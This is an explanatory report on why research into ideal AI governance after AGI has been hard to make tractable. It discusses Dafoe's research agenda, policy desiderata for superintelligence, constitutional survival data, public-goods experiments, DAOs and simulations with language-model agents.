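# Why research on ideal governance after AGI produced few results

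## What research on ideal AI governance set out to do

AI governance covers the norms, laws, policies and institutions that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence, and the study of all these. AI safety is the related engineering work of making a system do what its builders intend. Social scientists use "institution" to mean a durable set of rules that determines who may do what. Examples include parliaments, central banks, property law and the custom that a losing candidate concedes.

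Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, and "post-AGI" refers to the period after it is developed. Ideal governance is the study of which institutions would be best if people could cooperate enough to build them. Researchers in this field ask, for example, which agreement the United States and China would want if mistrust did not stand in the way, and what kind of order it should lead to. Researchers who study the politics of AI might instead ask which agreement the two countries are likely to sign.

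### Dafoe's agenda

In August 2018, the political scientist Allan Dafoe published *AI Governance*, a research agenda that established the study of ideal governance as part of the field. Dafoe directed the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. He wrote for scholars, policymakers and philanthropists who prioritized extreme risks. Many were effective altruists, who try to work out how money and careers can do the most good. At an effective altruism conference in Boston in 2017, he had already called for a careful look at "humanity's highest interests" in the era of transformative AI.

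Dafoe asked his readers to suppose that, a year from now, a leading laboratory concludes that a big push would give it systems within six to 24 months that are superhuman in fields such as cyber-operations, persuasion or AI research. He framed the governance problem as being ready for that moment. He saw four routes to catastrophe: a totalitarian state that surveillance and autonomous weapons make very hard to remove, war between great powers, AI systems whose goals depart from human values, and a slower loss in which competition makes everyone trade what they care about for power. He thought the right institutions were "plausibly close to a necessary and sufficient condition" for dealing with these risks, which would make it extremely important to work out what those institutions are.

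Dafoe sorted the research into three clusters and compared them to parts of planning a city. The technical landscape covers what AI systems will be able to do, when, and how hard it will be to make them safe. He compared this to the price and strength of steel. AI politics covers arms races, unemployment, public opinion and rivalry among firms and states, which he compared to quarrels among developers, residents and businesses. AI ideal governance is the master plan, and Dafoe summarized its question as "What would we cooperate to build if we could?" In the analogy, researchers in this cluster work out which infrastructure, laws and norms would make the best city, and propose plans on which the quarrelling parties might converge.

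### The case for a master plan

Dafoe gave two reasons for drawing up ideals. People can steer events better when they know what they want to achieve, and rivals cooperate more easily when they share an attractive picture of what cooperation would bring. The second reason limits how utopian an ideal can be, because a plan that only its designers like cannot coordinate anybody. Dafoe therefore wanted proposals that would appeal to publics and elites from different backgrounds and suit the interests of the powerful. He also wanted them to specify who decides what, under which conditions, by which voting rules and with what information.

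Dafoe also expected the work to be useful early. If several states pooled their AI programmes, their coalition would need a constitutional commitment to the common good, a way to assure the member publics that it was well run, and a way to show outsiders that it posed no threat to them. He thought that the problems of governing AI today overlap heavily with such future ones, so a good answer to either would help with the other. There was also a reason to hurry, because the eventual owners of the wealth that advanced AI creates will be harder to persuade to share it once they know who they are. For now they might agree, since nobody yet knows who the owners will be, people discount the distant future, and an extra billion means little to someone who already has many.

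Dafoe's lecture slides *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance* define governance descriptively as the processes by which people make and carry out decisions, and normatively as a good set of such processes, usually meaning effective, legitimate, inclusive and adaptive ones. Research on ideal governance uses the normative sense, so it has to specify what "good" means. The 2018 agenda therefore begins the cluster with values and principles. Its questions include what publics, cultural groups, AI researchers, governments and companies want from AI, how to mediate conflicts among them, whether human values are moving in some direction, and whether there are principles that would "learn with us" and keep people from large mistakes in the meantime. Dafoe saw a tension between two overarching principles, security and autonomy.

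That tension also appears in the part on institutions and mechanisms. Protection against unsafe AI, and against other dangerous technologies that AI might bring, could require central control of AI development, or close surveillance of every project together with the power to shut it down. But a tyrant would want to capture an institution with such powers. Dafoe named totalitarian capture and the tyranny of the majority as the two extremes of the danger, and listed the devices that countries already use against them: free elections, independent courts, divided powers, constitutional rights, and federalism. He did not claim to improve on these. Political scientists and economists had long studied such devices, though few had yet turned to AI, and he advised his readers to learn from these scholars and recruit them "rather than trying to reinvent good governance".

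The last part, on positive visions, is one paragraph long. Dafoe conceded that a feasible model of long-run governance was unlikely to produce a simple solution soon, but he thought a simple and appealing picture of the gains from cooperation could still help. If the gains are as vast as he believed, it is foolish to sacrifice safety by squabbling over shares of them.

The ideal governance section takes up four of the document's 53 pages, compared with nineteen for the technical landscape and fourteen for AI politics. It has three of the 118 footnotes, one of which reads only "Paretotopia?" All the clusters consist largely of questions, as a research agenda should, but in the others Dafoe could tie the questions to measured trends in the cost of computing, survey data on how European workers exposed to automation vote, and formal models of technology races. For ideal governance he had mostly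 the questions. He wrote that the cluster was "the least developed in this document" and also the least developed among the people who worked on AI governance.

### Twelve desiderata

The cluster's closest thing to a finding was *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2020), a paper by Dafoe, Carrick Flynn and the philosopher Nick Bostrom that first circulated in 2016. It assumes for the sake of argument that this century will bring superintelligence, meaning general AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive abilities, and examines what follows for policy.

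Their difficulty was that people disagree about values. An author can argue for one ethical theory, or can assume one and see where it leads, but either way most readers will hold a different theory. Bostrom and colleagues tried to go around the disagreement. Let *X* be the emphasis that a person now puts on some policy goal, say economic equality. Let *Y* be the special circumstances that superintelligence would bring. The authors then looked for a function *f* such that, whatever a person's *X*, the same person ought under *Y* to give the goal the emphasis *f*<sub>Y</sub>(*X*). In the simplest case the function adds a fixed amount:

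*f*<sub>Y</sub>(*X*) = *X* + *c*

A socialist and a libertarian start from very different values of *X*, and both should move up by *c*. The term "vector field" comes from mathematics, where it means an assignment of an arrow to every point of a space. Here each point is an ideology, and its arrow shows which way the new circumstances should push it. The method produces results only where the arrows broadly agree. If every ideology needed its own arrow, *f* would be, in the paper's words, "nothing more than a lookup table", and analysts would have to go back to arguing about values.

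They derived one desideratum, universal benefit, from risk. If superintelligence could destroy humanity, then a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI bears some of that risk without having agreed to it. Most ideas of fairness imply that people who impose a risk on others owe them something. So anyone who gives fairness any weight should want her to share in the benefits if things turn out well.

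Another starts from wealth. Suppose the world economy grew until 5 per cent of it could pay every human being $40,000 a year. For the 7.6 billion people of 2018, the payments would come to about $304 trillion, so total output would have to reach about $6 quadrillion. That is between 50 and 75 times its 2017 level, depending on how one measures output, or roughly six doublings. The objections to a basic income would then be much weaker, because a small share of output would provide a great deal. It would matter most that the powerful gave something, and less whether they gave half a per cent or 5 per cent. The idea is called epsilon-magnanimity, after the symbol mathematicians use for an arbitrarily small positive quantity.

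The full list has twelve entries under four headings.

| Heading | What would be unusual | What policy should favour more than usual |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Technology and wealth could grow very far, very fast | Expeditious progress |
| Efficiency | AI could cause destruction up to human extinction | AI safety |
| Efficiency | Failures of global coordination could be catastrophic | Conditional stabilisation: drastic measures, if nothing less would avert catastrophe |
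| Efficiency | Change could outrun existing institutions | Non-turbulence |
| Allocation | Everyone bears the risk, with or without consent | Universal benefit |
| Allocation | Tiny shares of output could satisfy many values | Epsilon-magnanimity |
| Allocation | Wealth and power could concentrate or change hands abruptly, and nobody knows who will gain | Continuity |
| Population | Digital minds might suffer unseen and in vast numbers | Prevention of "mind crime", the mistreatment of such minds |
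| Population | Digital minds could multiply very quickly | Population policy |
| Process | Decisions would turn on new, deep and technical questions | First-principles thinking, wisdom and technical understanding |
| Process | Events could move faster than treaties | Speed and decisiveness |
| Process | Principles such as consent could stop working as intended | Adaptability |

A list like this gives criteria for judging plans but does not propose one. It indicates which direction policy should move but not how far, and it doesn't weight the criteria for cases where they conflict. For example, conditional stabilisation might require a single decision-making agency over the whole world, or intensive global surveillance. But Bostrom and colleagues also argued that power should stay fairly widely spread, because most people would rather be sure of power over their own lives than gamble on power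 over others. The list can rule out a proposal that does badly on every criterion, but it can't rank two proposals that fail on different ones. Bostrom and colleagues did not claim the list was complete, and they left concrete proposals to further research, adding that these would probably have to fit the means and constraints of particular actors.

It is also hard to say how well established the list is. In *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, a reader who had spent six to eight hours on the paper found its arguments reasonable and unsurprising, but was unsure of its epistemic status and even of its goal. The reader also expected the points about allocation and process to hold for any technological revolution. If so, they are less specific to AI than the method requires. The reader still adopted the framing, sensibly relying in part on Bostrom's record instead of an independent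 check that might have taken 30 to 100 hours.

### What makes a question tractable

A question is tractable if a known method can, with realistic effort, produce an answer that others can check without taking the researcher's word for it. The question must be well posed, so that people who disagree about the answer still agree on what would count as an answer. The method, whether observation, experiment or proof, must be able to distinguish between rival answers.

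Dafoe had a more lenient standard. He considered a question more likely to be tractable if the researcher can describe a promising and well-defined strategy for answering it, if it can be studied on its own, or if it reduces to facts that can be established. The desiderata paper does well on the first criterion, since the vector field is a strategy, but less well on the last.

Funders use the same word for something else. When effective altruists compare problems, they commonly look at importance, tractability and neglectedness, and there tractability means progress per unit of added resources:

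tractability = (percentage of the problem solved) ÷ (percentage increase in resources)

A question can be tractable in one sense but not the other. Even if it has no method and no agreed form, it may be worth the time of the first few people who think about it, because they turn a muddle into several clearer questions. And a question with an excellent method may be a poor use of the next grant if two hundred people are already working on it. Dafoe's agenda contains both senses within a few lines. He told researchers to look for what is important, tractable and neglected, which are the funders' three criteria, but then explained "tractable" by the state of the question rather than by the return on money. Someone who calls ideal governance intractable could mean either, so it helps to find out which. From here on, this report uses the word in the researcher's sense.

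### Four questions put to the tests

*Where do the bottlenecks in chip supply lie?* Dafoe asked where bottlenecks in AI progress were likely, and listed computing power first among the inputs to that progress. The question about chips is well posed once a bottleneck is defined as a stage of production at which very few firms can do the work and a newcomer would need years to join them. Researchers can then answer it by a laborious but simple method, listing the stages, counting the suppliers at each, and estimating how long a replacement would take. Rival answers can be judged quickly. A stage with forty suppliers is an unlikely bottleneck, whereas one Dutch company, ASML, has for years been the only seller of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Others can check the result against company accounts, trade records and the knowledge of engineers, and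 will be able to tell when it goes out of date.

*Can voters manipulate a voting rule?* A voter manipulates a rule by misreporting a preference to get a better outcome. Suppose nine voters choose among three candidates, and the candidate with the most first choices wins. Four voters rank the candidates A, B, C; three rank them B, C, A; two rank them C, B, A. If everyone is honest, A wins with four votes. If the last two voters pretend that B is their favourite, B wins with five, and they prefer B to A. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a general result. If a rule picks a single winner from the voters' rankings without using chance, at least three candidates can win under it, and no single voter dictates the outcome, then in some election some voter gains by misreporting. The question is exact, and anyone with the patience can check each step of the proof.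 The theorem would also hold for digital minds, provided that they rank the candidates, but it does not tell a constitution-maker which rule to adopt.

*Why did a past plan for international control fail?* On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the US representative to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented an American plan to bring atomic energy under international control. The plan failed (Williams 2005), and Dafoe listed it among the episodes from which governance researchers might learn. It grew out of the Acheson–Lilienthal report, which, according to the Los Alamos National Laboratory, relied more on transparency and cooperation between the Americans and the Soviets than on immediate punishment. Baruch made late changes to the plan, which may explain its failure. Another possible explanation is the underlying bargain. As described in the forum post *you need to know about the baruch plan*,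 the terms look lopsided, with intrusive inspections now in return for a promise that the United States would eventually give up its own weapons. Negotiations continued until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

Archival evidence can support or undermine these explanations. If Soviet records show that Stalin meant to have a bomb whatever Washington offered, Baruch's wording mattered little. Others can check the same documents, and some have. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan* examined why the plan failed while the United States was preparing for a new round of arms talks, and *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) reviewed the years 1944 to 1951 for lessons about powerful technologies. It is harder to establish why the plan failed, because a large event has many causes, historians can weigh them differently in good faith, and nobody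 can run 1946 again with a different envoy. The question passes the test of checking and partly passes the other two. The step from history to advice is even weaker. One of the lessons on Dafoe's slides, "Cooperation hinges on trust", is believable but would be hard to refute.

The question closest to the ideal governance cluster's purpose was which constitution suits a world where AI does nearly all the work. It is hard to answer because it is unclear what "suits" means. People disagree about what a constitution is for, but today they at least share a rough idea of whom it serves. Bostrom and colleagues showed how people could lose even that shared idea. If some digital minds can vote and copy themselves, a society must refuse equal votes to some persons, restrict the creation of new persons, or accept that votes go to whoever can afford the copies. Each option gives up something that most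 democrats would regard as settled.

Designers can still propose rules and work out their effects. Under one scheme in the paper, a voter who creates a copy or a child splits the vote with it, so each "clan" keeps the same total however much it multiplies. The economist Robin Hanson has suggested weighting votes by the speed at which a digital mind runs, which would remove the advantage of running many slow, cheap copies but would favour minds rich enough to run fast. These are real results that a reader can check with pencil and paper, but they do not settle which scheme is better. That depends on what copies cost, who controls them, whether they have interests of their own, and how much a democrat should care about equality between persons when people can choose how many persons to create. The first three are facts about a world that nobody has seen, and knowing them would not resolve the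 fourth, which is a dispute about values. Two careful designers can therefore find no mistake in each other's reasoning and still recommend different constitutions.

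## Learning without observed outcomes

In most practical fields, two designers who disagreed like this would try both designs and see which worked better. Engineers test aircraft this way, and governments have done something similar, more slowly, with pensions, courts and electoral rules. What the designers of post-AGI constitutions lack is feedback, meaning an observed outcome that counts for one proposed answer and against another. The argument that this makes their question hard to research has four steps:

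1. People improve institutions mainly by trying them, seeing what goes wrong and correcting it.
2. No post-AGI society exists, so nobody has seen how any institution performs in one.
3. The way institutions perform in existing societies does not show which of two designs would do better after AGI.
4. Therefore nobody can use results to choose between rival designs for a post-AGI society.

The conclusion depends on the claim about existing societies, which is also the easiest claim to doubt. People have watched hundreds of constitutions succeed or fail, and experimenters have watched many small groups choose their own rules. Some of this evidence might apply to governance after AGI.

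### Popper on blueprints

The philosopher of science Karl Popper gave a classic defence of trial and correction in *Ideal and reality in society*, a lecture he wrote in 1940. He contrasted two kinds of reformer. A utopian social engineer first works out the ideal state, at least in outline, and then looks for steps towards it. A piecemeal social engineer looks for the worst present evil and changes a single institution, such as a health insurance scheme or an arbitration court, to reduce that evil, then watches what happens and adjusts.

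Much of Popper's case rests on what each reformer can learn. If a new insurance scheme fails, the damage is limited and people can see roughly what to change. If a government rebuilds everything at once, it can't tell which change caused which effect. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* puts this difficulty at the centre of his objection. The government also has to ignore many complaints to finish the plan, and complaints are how it would find out about its mistakes. Rebuilding a society also takes so long that people's ideals are likely to change before it is finished, so steps already taken may lead away from the new goal.

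Popper noted that a utopian might say small experiments teach little, because socialism in one factory or village differs so much from socialism in a whole country. He agreed about the isolated village, because people want to know how an institution works under normal social conditions, which a village cut off from society does not have. But he thought this was a reason to change one institution inside a working society, where it has to fit in with all the others.

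Popper also compared reform to mechanical engineering. An engineer can plan an entire factory on paper, but only because earlier engineers built worse factories and improved them part by part. He argued that large-scale design works once people have that experience, "and even then only within the realm of these experiences". A society in which AI does nearly all the work lies outside that realm, because nobody has run even a town that way.

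This diagnosis fits ideal governance after AGI very well, but the advice fits less well, because piecemeal reform depends on errors being small and easy to reverse. Dafoe feared, among other catastrophes, a totalitarian state that its subjects would find almost impossible to remove. If the first serious mistake could be permanent, designers can't rely on trial and adjustment and have to get more right beforehand. If AI takes over work gradually, governments can alter one institution at a time and learn as they go, but if it does so within the six to 24 months of Dafoe's scenario, they would have time for very few rounds of correction.

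It can also be hard to tell in advance which reforms are piecemeal. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper counted at least the early Soviet experiments as piecemeal when he wrote his main political works in the 1940s. The Soviet programme included the collectivization of agriculture, which led to some 10 million deaths. The full facts were not yet widely known when he wrote, and he later became a firm opponent of Soviet communism.

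### When to trust experienced judgement

A funder who can't wait for outcomes might ask experienced people what they think. *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) gives two conditions for trusting expert intuition. The two psychologists agreed on these conditions although they had expected to disagree, since Daniel Kahneman had spent his career studying errors of judgement and Gary Klein had studied how nurses and fire commanders make good decisions in seconds.

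The environment has to be regular, with stable links between noticeable cues and what happens next. The person also needs long practice with quick, clear feedback to learn those links. A nurse on a ward for newborns has both. Infections produce early signs, she sees many infants, and she soon finds out which of them were ill. A stock picker gets plenty of practice and feedback but lacks stable cues, because if public information could predict how a share will do, the price would already reflect it. Kahneman and Klein grouped long-term political forecasting with stock picking, citing Philip Tetlock's finding that experienced experts did no better at it than untrained newspaper readers.

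People have had no chance to learn how to judge post-AGI institutions, because there have been no cases to practise on. Politics in such a world might follow stable patterns, but even if it did, no one today could have learned them from experience. Similarly, someone who has never seen a game of chess has no useful intuitions about where to move the bishop, even though the game is perfectly regular.

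Expertise in related fields helps less than it seems to. Kahneman and Klein used the term "fractionated expertise" for skill at some of a professional's tasks but not at others that seem similar. A financial analyst may be good at judging whether a company will sell its products, yet have no skill at judging whether its shares are underpriced. Similarly, a lawyer who has helped to draft ten constitutions knows a great deal, as does an engineer who trains AI systems, but neither has practised designing governance for a world with AGI. They also can't rely on how confident they feel, because people feel just as confident about intuitions that aren't based on skill.

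These findings concern intuition, or judgement without a worked-out reason, and don't count against explicit argument. Readers can check the proof of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem on manipulable voting rules without any feedback from outcomes. So anyone comparing post-AGI institutions now has to rely on reasoning that others can follow and on evidence from other settings.

### Three kinds of study

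In *Ideal governance (for companies, countries and more)*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, asked how anyone should set up a system of governance from scratch, whether for a firm, a club or a state. The heads of several organisations had told him that no ordinary corporate structure suited them, because much more was at stake than their shareholders' money. His example was a company whose AI might change the world. He wanted to send them to somebody who had read all the literature on their options, but he knew of no such person and not much literature. He imagined that research on the question could include brainstorming, theory in the style of economics, and empirical studies.

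Brainstorming can produce new designs for institutions. Karnofsky's list included picking 1,000 Americans at random, giving them several months to study the presidential candidates, and letting only them vote. Another idea would divide a budget in proportion to votes, so that a coalition with 20 per cent of the seats controls 20 per cent of the money. Under a third, the constitution would require its own replacement every so many years. Lists like this are useful because most states and companies copy a handful of templates, but they don't help designers decide which option to use.

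Theory can remove some of the candidates. Take quadratic voting, also on Karnofsky's list, in which people spend credits on votes and *n* votes on one issue cost *n*² credits. The *n*th vote then costs *n*² − (*n* − 1)² = 2*n* − 1, so the first costs one credit and the fifth costs nine. Someone who cares about three times as much as a neighbour will buy about three times as many votes, and the total roughly reflects how strongly people feel. But suppose a voter can split into *k* persons, through false accounts or, in the case of a digital mind, by copying itself. Each copy buys *n*/*k* votes, and together they pay

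*k* × (*n*/*k*)² = *n*²/*k*

Under simple quadratic voting, one person needs 25 credits to cast five votes, but five copies of that person casting one vote each need only 5 credits in total. A designer can conclude from this, without observing a digital mind, that the system would fail wherever new persons are easy to create.

That kind of result depends on its assumptions, and theorists have studied some questions more than others. Karnofsky found a lot of work on voting methods but was not aware of similar theory on how many chambers a legislature should have or how hard a constitution should be to change.

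He expected the most useful empirical research to be qualitative. Researchers would collect reports of the problems that did and didn't come up when companies, co-operatives, group houses or even school lunch tables tried unusual rules. He was less interested in statistics on, for example, how board structure affects profits. He also warned that a formal structure can turn into something quite different in practice, depending on who is in charge and what habits they bring.

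### The constitutional record

Political scientists have nonetheless learned a good deal by counting. In *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007) set out to record every new constitution, amendment and suspension in every independent state from 1789 to 2006. They found 792 constitutional systems, of which countries had replaced 518 and formally suspended 82. The other 192 were still in force. To estimate how long constitutions last, they used survival analysis, a method from medicine that gives the risk of an ending at each age. It can include constitutions still in force without anyone having to guess when they will end.

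Constitutions lasted 17 years on average. About 7 per cent ended within two years, half ended within 18, and only 19 per cent lasted 50. The average was 32 years in Western Europe, but 12.4 in Latin America and 10.2 in Africa.

Elkins and his co-authors tested an explanation that starts with a head of government who wants more power than the constitution allows. A war or an economic crisis makes breaking the rules more tempting. The ruler then considers whether judges, legislators, citizens or others would enforce them. If they would, and the constitution is easy to amend, the ruler will tend to change it lawfully instead of discarding it. Brazil's 1934 constitution barred Getúlio Vargas from re-election, but it was new and had few defenders, so he declared it void in 1937. Decades later, presidents in Brazil, Argentina and Colombia who wanted further terms obtained amendments instead, and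 their constitutions survived. Across the dataset, constitutions lasted longer when the public took part in adopting them and when they were easy to amend.

Research on the length of constitutions shows the value of observed outcomes. In 2007 Elkins and colleagues thought that a short, general constitution would be easier to adapt, and there was some evidence from American states that shorter ones last longer. But Ginsburg and Melton (2014), in *Norway's Enduring Constitution*, found that across all countries, more detailed constitutions last longer. They suggested that parties who could agree on details already trusted one another, and that clear rules help in a crisis. Both views are plausible, and without a record of how long constitutions had lasted, two designers could have argued about them for a long time.

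Norway's constitution of 1814 was one of only 14 constitutions, out of more than 900, to last 100 years. Ginsburg and Melton attribute this largely to flexibility. For two centuries Norwegians have changed it piecemeal, the method Popper favored. They have amended it 316 times, in 67 different years, and in the process turned a monarchy whose voters were property holders and civil servants into a parliamentary democracy.

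The record has limits even as a guide to ordinary states. It measures survival rather than quality. A dictator's constitution may last because nobody dares to replace it, and the one Augusto Pinochet commissioned for Chile outlived his rule. Countries also choose their own constitutions, so flexible ones may be more common in places that would have been stable anyway. Researchers can adjust for wealth, ethnic divisions and past crises, but not for everything. The US Constitution, the most famous case, is also an exception. It has little of the flexibility, inclusion or detail that Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton associate with a long life, as they acknowledged in *The Endurance of National Constitutions*.

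The more serious gap for a post-AGI world concerns how constitutions are enforced. Every ruler in the record needed other people's cooperation. Soldiers could refuse to fire, clerks could stall orders and taxpayers could stop paying. If AI systems did the work of soldiers and clerks, and taxes came from automated firms, a ruler could break the constitution without most people's help. None of the 792 systems operated under those conditions, so the record can't be used to estimate how long a constitution would last under them.

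Defenders of this evidence can reply that it supports a mechanism as well as an average. In any century, if circumstances change and nobody can lawfully change the rules, people will break or replace them. Elkins and colleagues also treated the best degree of flexibility as depending partly on the rate of technological change, so faster change should call for more flexibility. This seems right, and the record supports more flexibility, but it doesn't show how much would be too much. Even Norway's procedure requires a general election between the proposal of an amendment and its adoption. Norwegian parliaments sit for four years, so Dafoe's entire final push could happen between the two. But a much faster procedure would make it easier for rulers to rewrite the limits on their own power.

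### Letting people choose their rules

In a laboratory, the experimenter can hold everything fixed except the rules. In *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions*, Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006) divided 84 participants into sets of twelve and ran 30 rounds. In each round, every participant chose between two groups with different rules, received 20 tokens, and decided how many to put into the group's common pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.6 and shared it equally among the group's members. In one of the groups, members could then spend tokens to reward or punish each other. Each token spent on punishment took three tokens from the target.

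The payoffs create a conflict between self-interest and the common good. If all twelve join the same group and contribute all 20 of their tokens, each ends the round with 20 × 1.6 = 32 tokens. If one contributes nothing while the other eleven give 20 each, the free-rider keeps 20 and receives a twelfth of 352, for a total of 49.3, which is 17.3 more than by contributing. If the others together spend six tokens on punishment, the free-rider loses 18 tokens, more than the gain from not contributing.

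At first, about a third of the participants chose the group with punishment. By the end, more than nine in ten were in it and contributing nearly everything they had, while contributions in the other group had collapsed. Seven European laboratories later repeated the experiment with 1,008 participants. The original result held up clearly in five and was weaker, though in the same direction, in the other two.

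Participants surveyed before the first round of this experiment would have favored the institution that did worse. They learned which rules suited them by living under both sets. Dafoe's agenda included asking publics what they want from AI, which is reasonable, but people asked today about life after AGI would be answering without comparable experience.

Popper might have compared the laboratory to his isolated village, since the players are strangers who risk a little money for an hour or two. Even if one accepts it as a model of society, it lacks the great inequality of power that a post-AGI world could well have. Any participant could punish any other at the same price, but rivals might find it almost impossible to hurt a state or company with far more capable AI than theirs.

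Here the case for mechanisms is stronger, because the condition for deterrence can be written down. Let *p* be the number of tokens the others spend on punishment, *r* the damage that each does, and *g* the gain from cheating. A self-interested player stops cheating when

*p* × *r* > *g*

In the experiment *g* was 17.3 and *r* was 3, so six tokens were enough. If *r* fell to 1, the others would need 18 tokens. If a powerful cheat could shield itself enough to lower *r* to 0.1, they would need 174 and would probably give up. The inequality should hold for any party that cares about its losses, human or not. Any plan that relies on mutual punishment has to keep *r* high for the strongest member, which gives a designer something specific to check. But whether such a plan would work after AGI depends on the value of *r* then, which the experiment can't establish.

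### Organisations run by token holders

Some online organisations let researchers study governance with more money at stake than in a laboratory and fewer obstacles than in a state. In a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), members hold digital tokens and vote on how to run a piece of software and spend a shared fund. Each token usually gives its holder one vote, and software can carry out the decision automatically.

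In *Cause Exploration*, an entry in an Open Philanthropy essay contest, the technology entrepreneur Ted Suzman (2022) recommended testing governance in such organisations. He pointed out that anyone can start one without permission, that their members like to experiment, and that a design that works could spread quickly. He gave the example of Compound, a lending service whose ready-made voting system many other projects adopted.

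Suzman thought Compound's voting system was very bad, because voting by token gives power to the rich and invites bribery. Projects copied it because it was already in use and easy to install. He hoped a better design could spread in the same way, and perhaps it could. But the episode also shows that adoption is poor feedback on a design's quality, since ranking voting systems by the number of organisations that used them would have put this one near the top.

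Clearer evidence came later, in July 2024, when a bloc of large Compound holders passed a proposal, by about 682,000 votes to 634,000, to put 499,000 of the organisation's tokens, worth around $24 million, into an investment scheme that the bloc ran. The bloc gave up the plan after bargaining with other members. Karnofsky wanted researchers to collect observed failures of this kind, and this one counts against a particular rule for a reason that others can examine.

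Suzman's broader case for the field rests on estimates that he called very sketchy. He put the chance that $100 million would greatly improve decisions in new institutions at 2 per cent, the chance that such institutions would come to hold over a third of world power at 25 per cent, and the chance that better decisions would then prevent an existential catastrophe at 0.6 per cent. He gave the product as about 0.3 per cent, but it is 0.003 per cent, a hundred times less. Correcting the error removes most of the return he calculated, though governance trials could still be worth funding.

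DAOs resemble a post-AGI society in one way that no country does. One person can easily open a thousand accounts, so a DAO can't give each account an equal vote. Most instead allocated votes by the number of tokens held, which amounts to rule by wealth. Bostrom and colleagues raised the same problem about digital minds that can copy themselves, so this mechanism appears to apply well to a post-AGI society.

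DAOs have nothing like the full power of a state. A token holder who dislikes a decision can sell and leave, and still lives in a country with courts and police. The inhabitants of a post-AGI world might have nowhere else to go. The possibility of leaving limits what a majority can do to a minority, so even a long and peaceful record in a DAO would not show how the same rule would perform where people cannot leave. DAOs also choose their own rules, as countries do, so a comparison between them mixes the effect of a rule with the effect of the kind of people who chose it.

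### Societies of simulated agents

Researchers can now run experiments with AI agents instead of people. Giorgio Piatti and colleagues built an early example, GovSim, in 2024. In one of its scenarios, five agents run by a language model share a lake that holds at most 100 tonnes of fish. Each month they decide how much to catch and then discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-tonne limit, but if less than 5 tonnes remain, the stock collapses permanently. Starting from a full lake, the agents can catch 10 tonnes each, or 50 in total, every month indefinitely. If each catches 12, the stock falls to 40 tonnes and recovers to 80 in the first month, falls to 20 and recovers to 40 in the second, and is gone in the third.

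Piatti and colleagues tested 15 language models. Most exhausted the resource, and even the best kept it from running out for the full twelve months in fewer than 54 per cent of runs. The agents did worse when they could not talk and better when the researchers prompted them to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did.

Companies have long since replaced the models of 2024, so the scores don't describe current models. A later study raises a problem that better scores would not remove. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) had language models play a version of the game that Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach had given to people, in which players choose whether to join a group with sanctions. The models behaved in four ways: some built up a high level of cooperation and kept it, some alternated between cooperating and not cooperating, some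 cooperated less and less, and some followed a fixed strategy whatever happened. OpenAI's o1 series, which produces a long chain of reasoning before it answers, cooperated poorly, while some simpler models cooperated well.

The same rules produced good or bad results depending on which model was playing. Results from the human experiment varied too, but all seven laboratories that repeated it found an effect in the same direction. Findings about an institution tested with AI agents also depend on the model used, and nobody knows which of today's models, if any, the systems of a post-AGI society will resemble. Designers can't assume that more capable agents will cooperate better, since the models built for reasoning did worse here.

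Simulation is the only one of these substitutes whose subjects are AI systems. If AI agents will one day negotiate, trade and manage shared resources, how they behave under different rules is worth knowing for its own sake, and the evidence should improve as researchers test newer systems. Simulations are also cheap enough that researchers can run one a thousand times under the same constitution, change a single clause, and run it a thousand times more, which a constitutional historian can never do.

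These societies contain no people, though, and post-AGI institutions would exist largely for the sake of people. When a simulated lake runs out of fish, nobody goes hungry, and the experimenter starts another run. A language model can play a citizen who objects to a law, but it draws on what people have written about the world before AGI. Some mechanisms in the simulations don't depend on who the players are, as defenders can fairly point out. Taking 60 tonnes a month ruins the lake whether the fishers are humans or software. But a designer could work that out by arithmetic, without the simulation. The simulation adds information about how agents behave in that situation, and that behavior changes from model to model.

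### Carrying a result to a new setting

Social scientists meet a milder form of this problem whenever they apply a result from one country to another. The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim worked out conditions under which such a step is legitimate. In a simple case, the effect of a policy depends on some circumstance *z*, and the two settings differ only in how common each value of *z* is. Researchers can then take the effects they measured and reweight them:

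*E*<sub>new</sub> = Σ<sub>*z*</sub> *E*(*z*) × *P*<sub>new</sub>(*z*)

Here *E*(*z*) is the effect measured under circumstance *z*, and *P*<sub>new</sub>(*z*) is how often that circumstance occurs in the new setting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that easy amendment adds 10 years to a constitution's life where technology changes slowly and 30 years where it changes fast. If technology changes slowly in a fifth of the countries in a new group and fast in the rest, the expected effect for that group is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 30 = 26 years.

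The calculation requires a measured value of *E*(*z*) for every circumstance that occurs in the new setting. Some of those values are missing for a post-AGI society, because nobody has measured the effect of easy amendment where technology changes as much in a month as it used to in a decade, or where a ruler doesn't need human soldiers. Researchers must also know which circumstances matter, and they may not have listed some that matter after AGI because those were constant throughout history. For example, nobody had a reason to list the slow growth in the number of voters until people began to think about digital minds.

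Defenders of mechanisms are in effect proposing to fill the gaps with theory. They don't need to have observed *r* = 0.1 in a laboratory, because they can work out what a self-interested player would do from the inequality for deterrence. This approach is sensible, and it means the claim that existing societies cannot help to tell designs apart is too strong. Designers already have grounds to reject simple quadratic voting among minds that can copy themselves, or a treaty that depends on punishing a member whom nobody can hurt. They would also have grounds to distrust a constitution that no one can amend.

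The remaining designs are much harder to rank because each combines mechanisms that work against one another. Easy amendment lets a constitution keep up with technology but also helps a ruler remove term limits. In the countries that Elkins and his co-authors studied, the balance between these effects depended on how readily other people would resist, and researchers could estimate it from hundreds of cases. After AGI, the balance would depend on how much people could still resist and how fast the rules needed to change. Two designers who agree on both mechanisms may still disagree about the amendment procedure because they guess differently about those two quantities.

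## Deep uncertainty about the world after AGI

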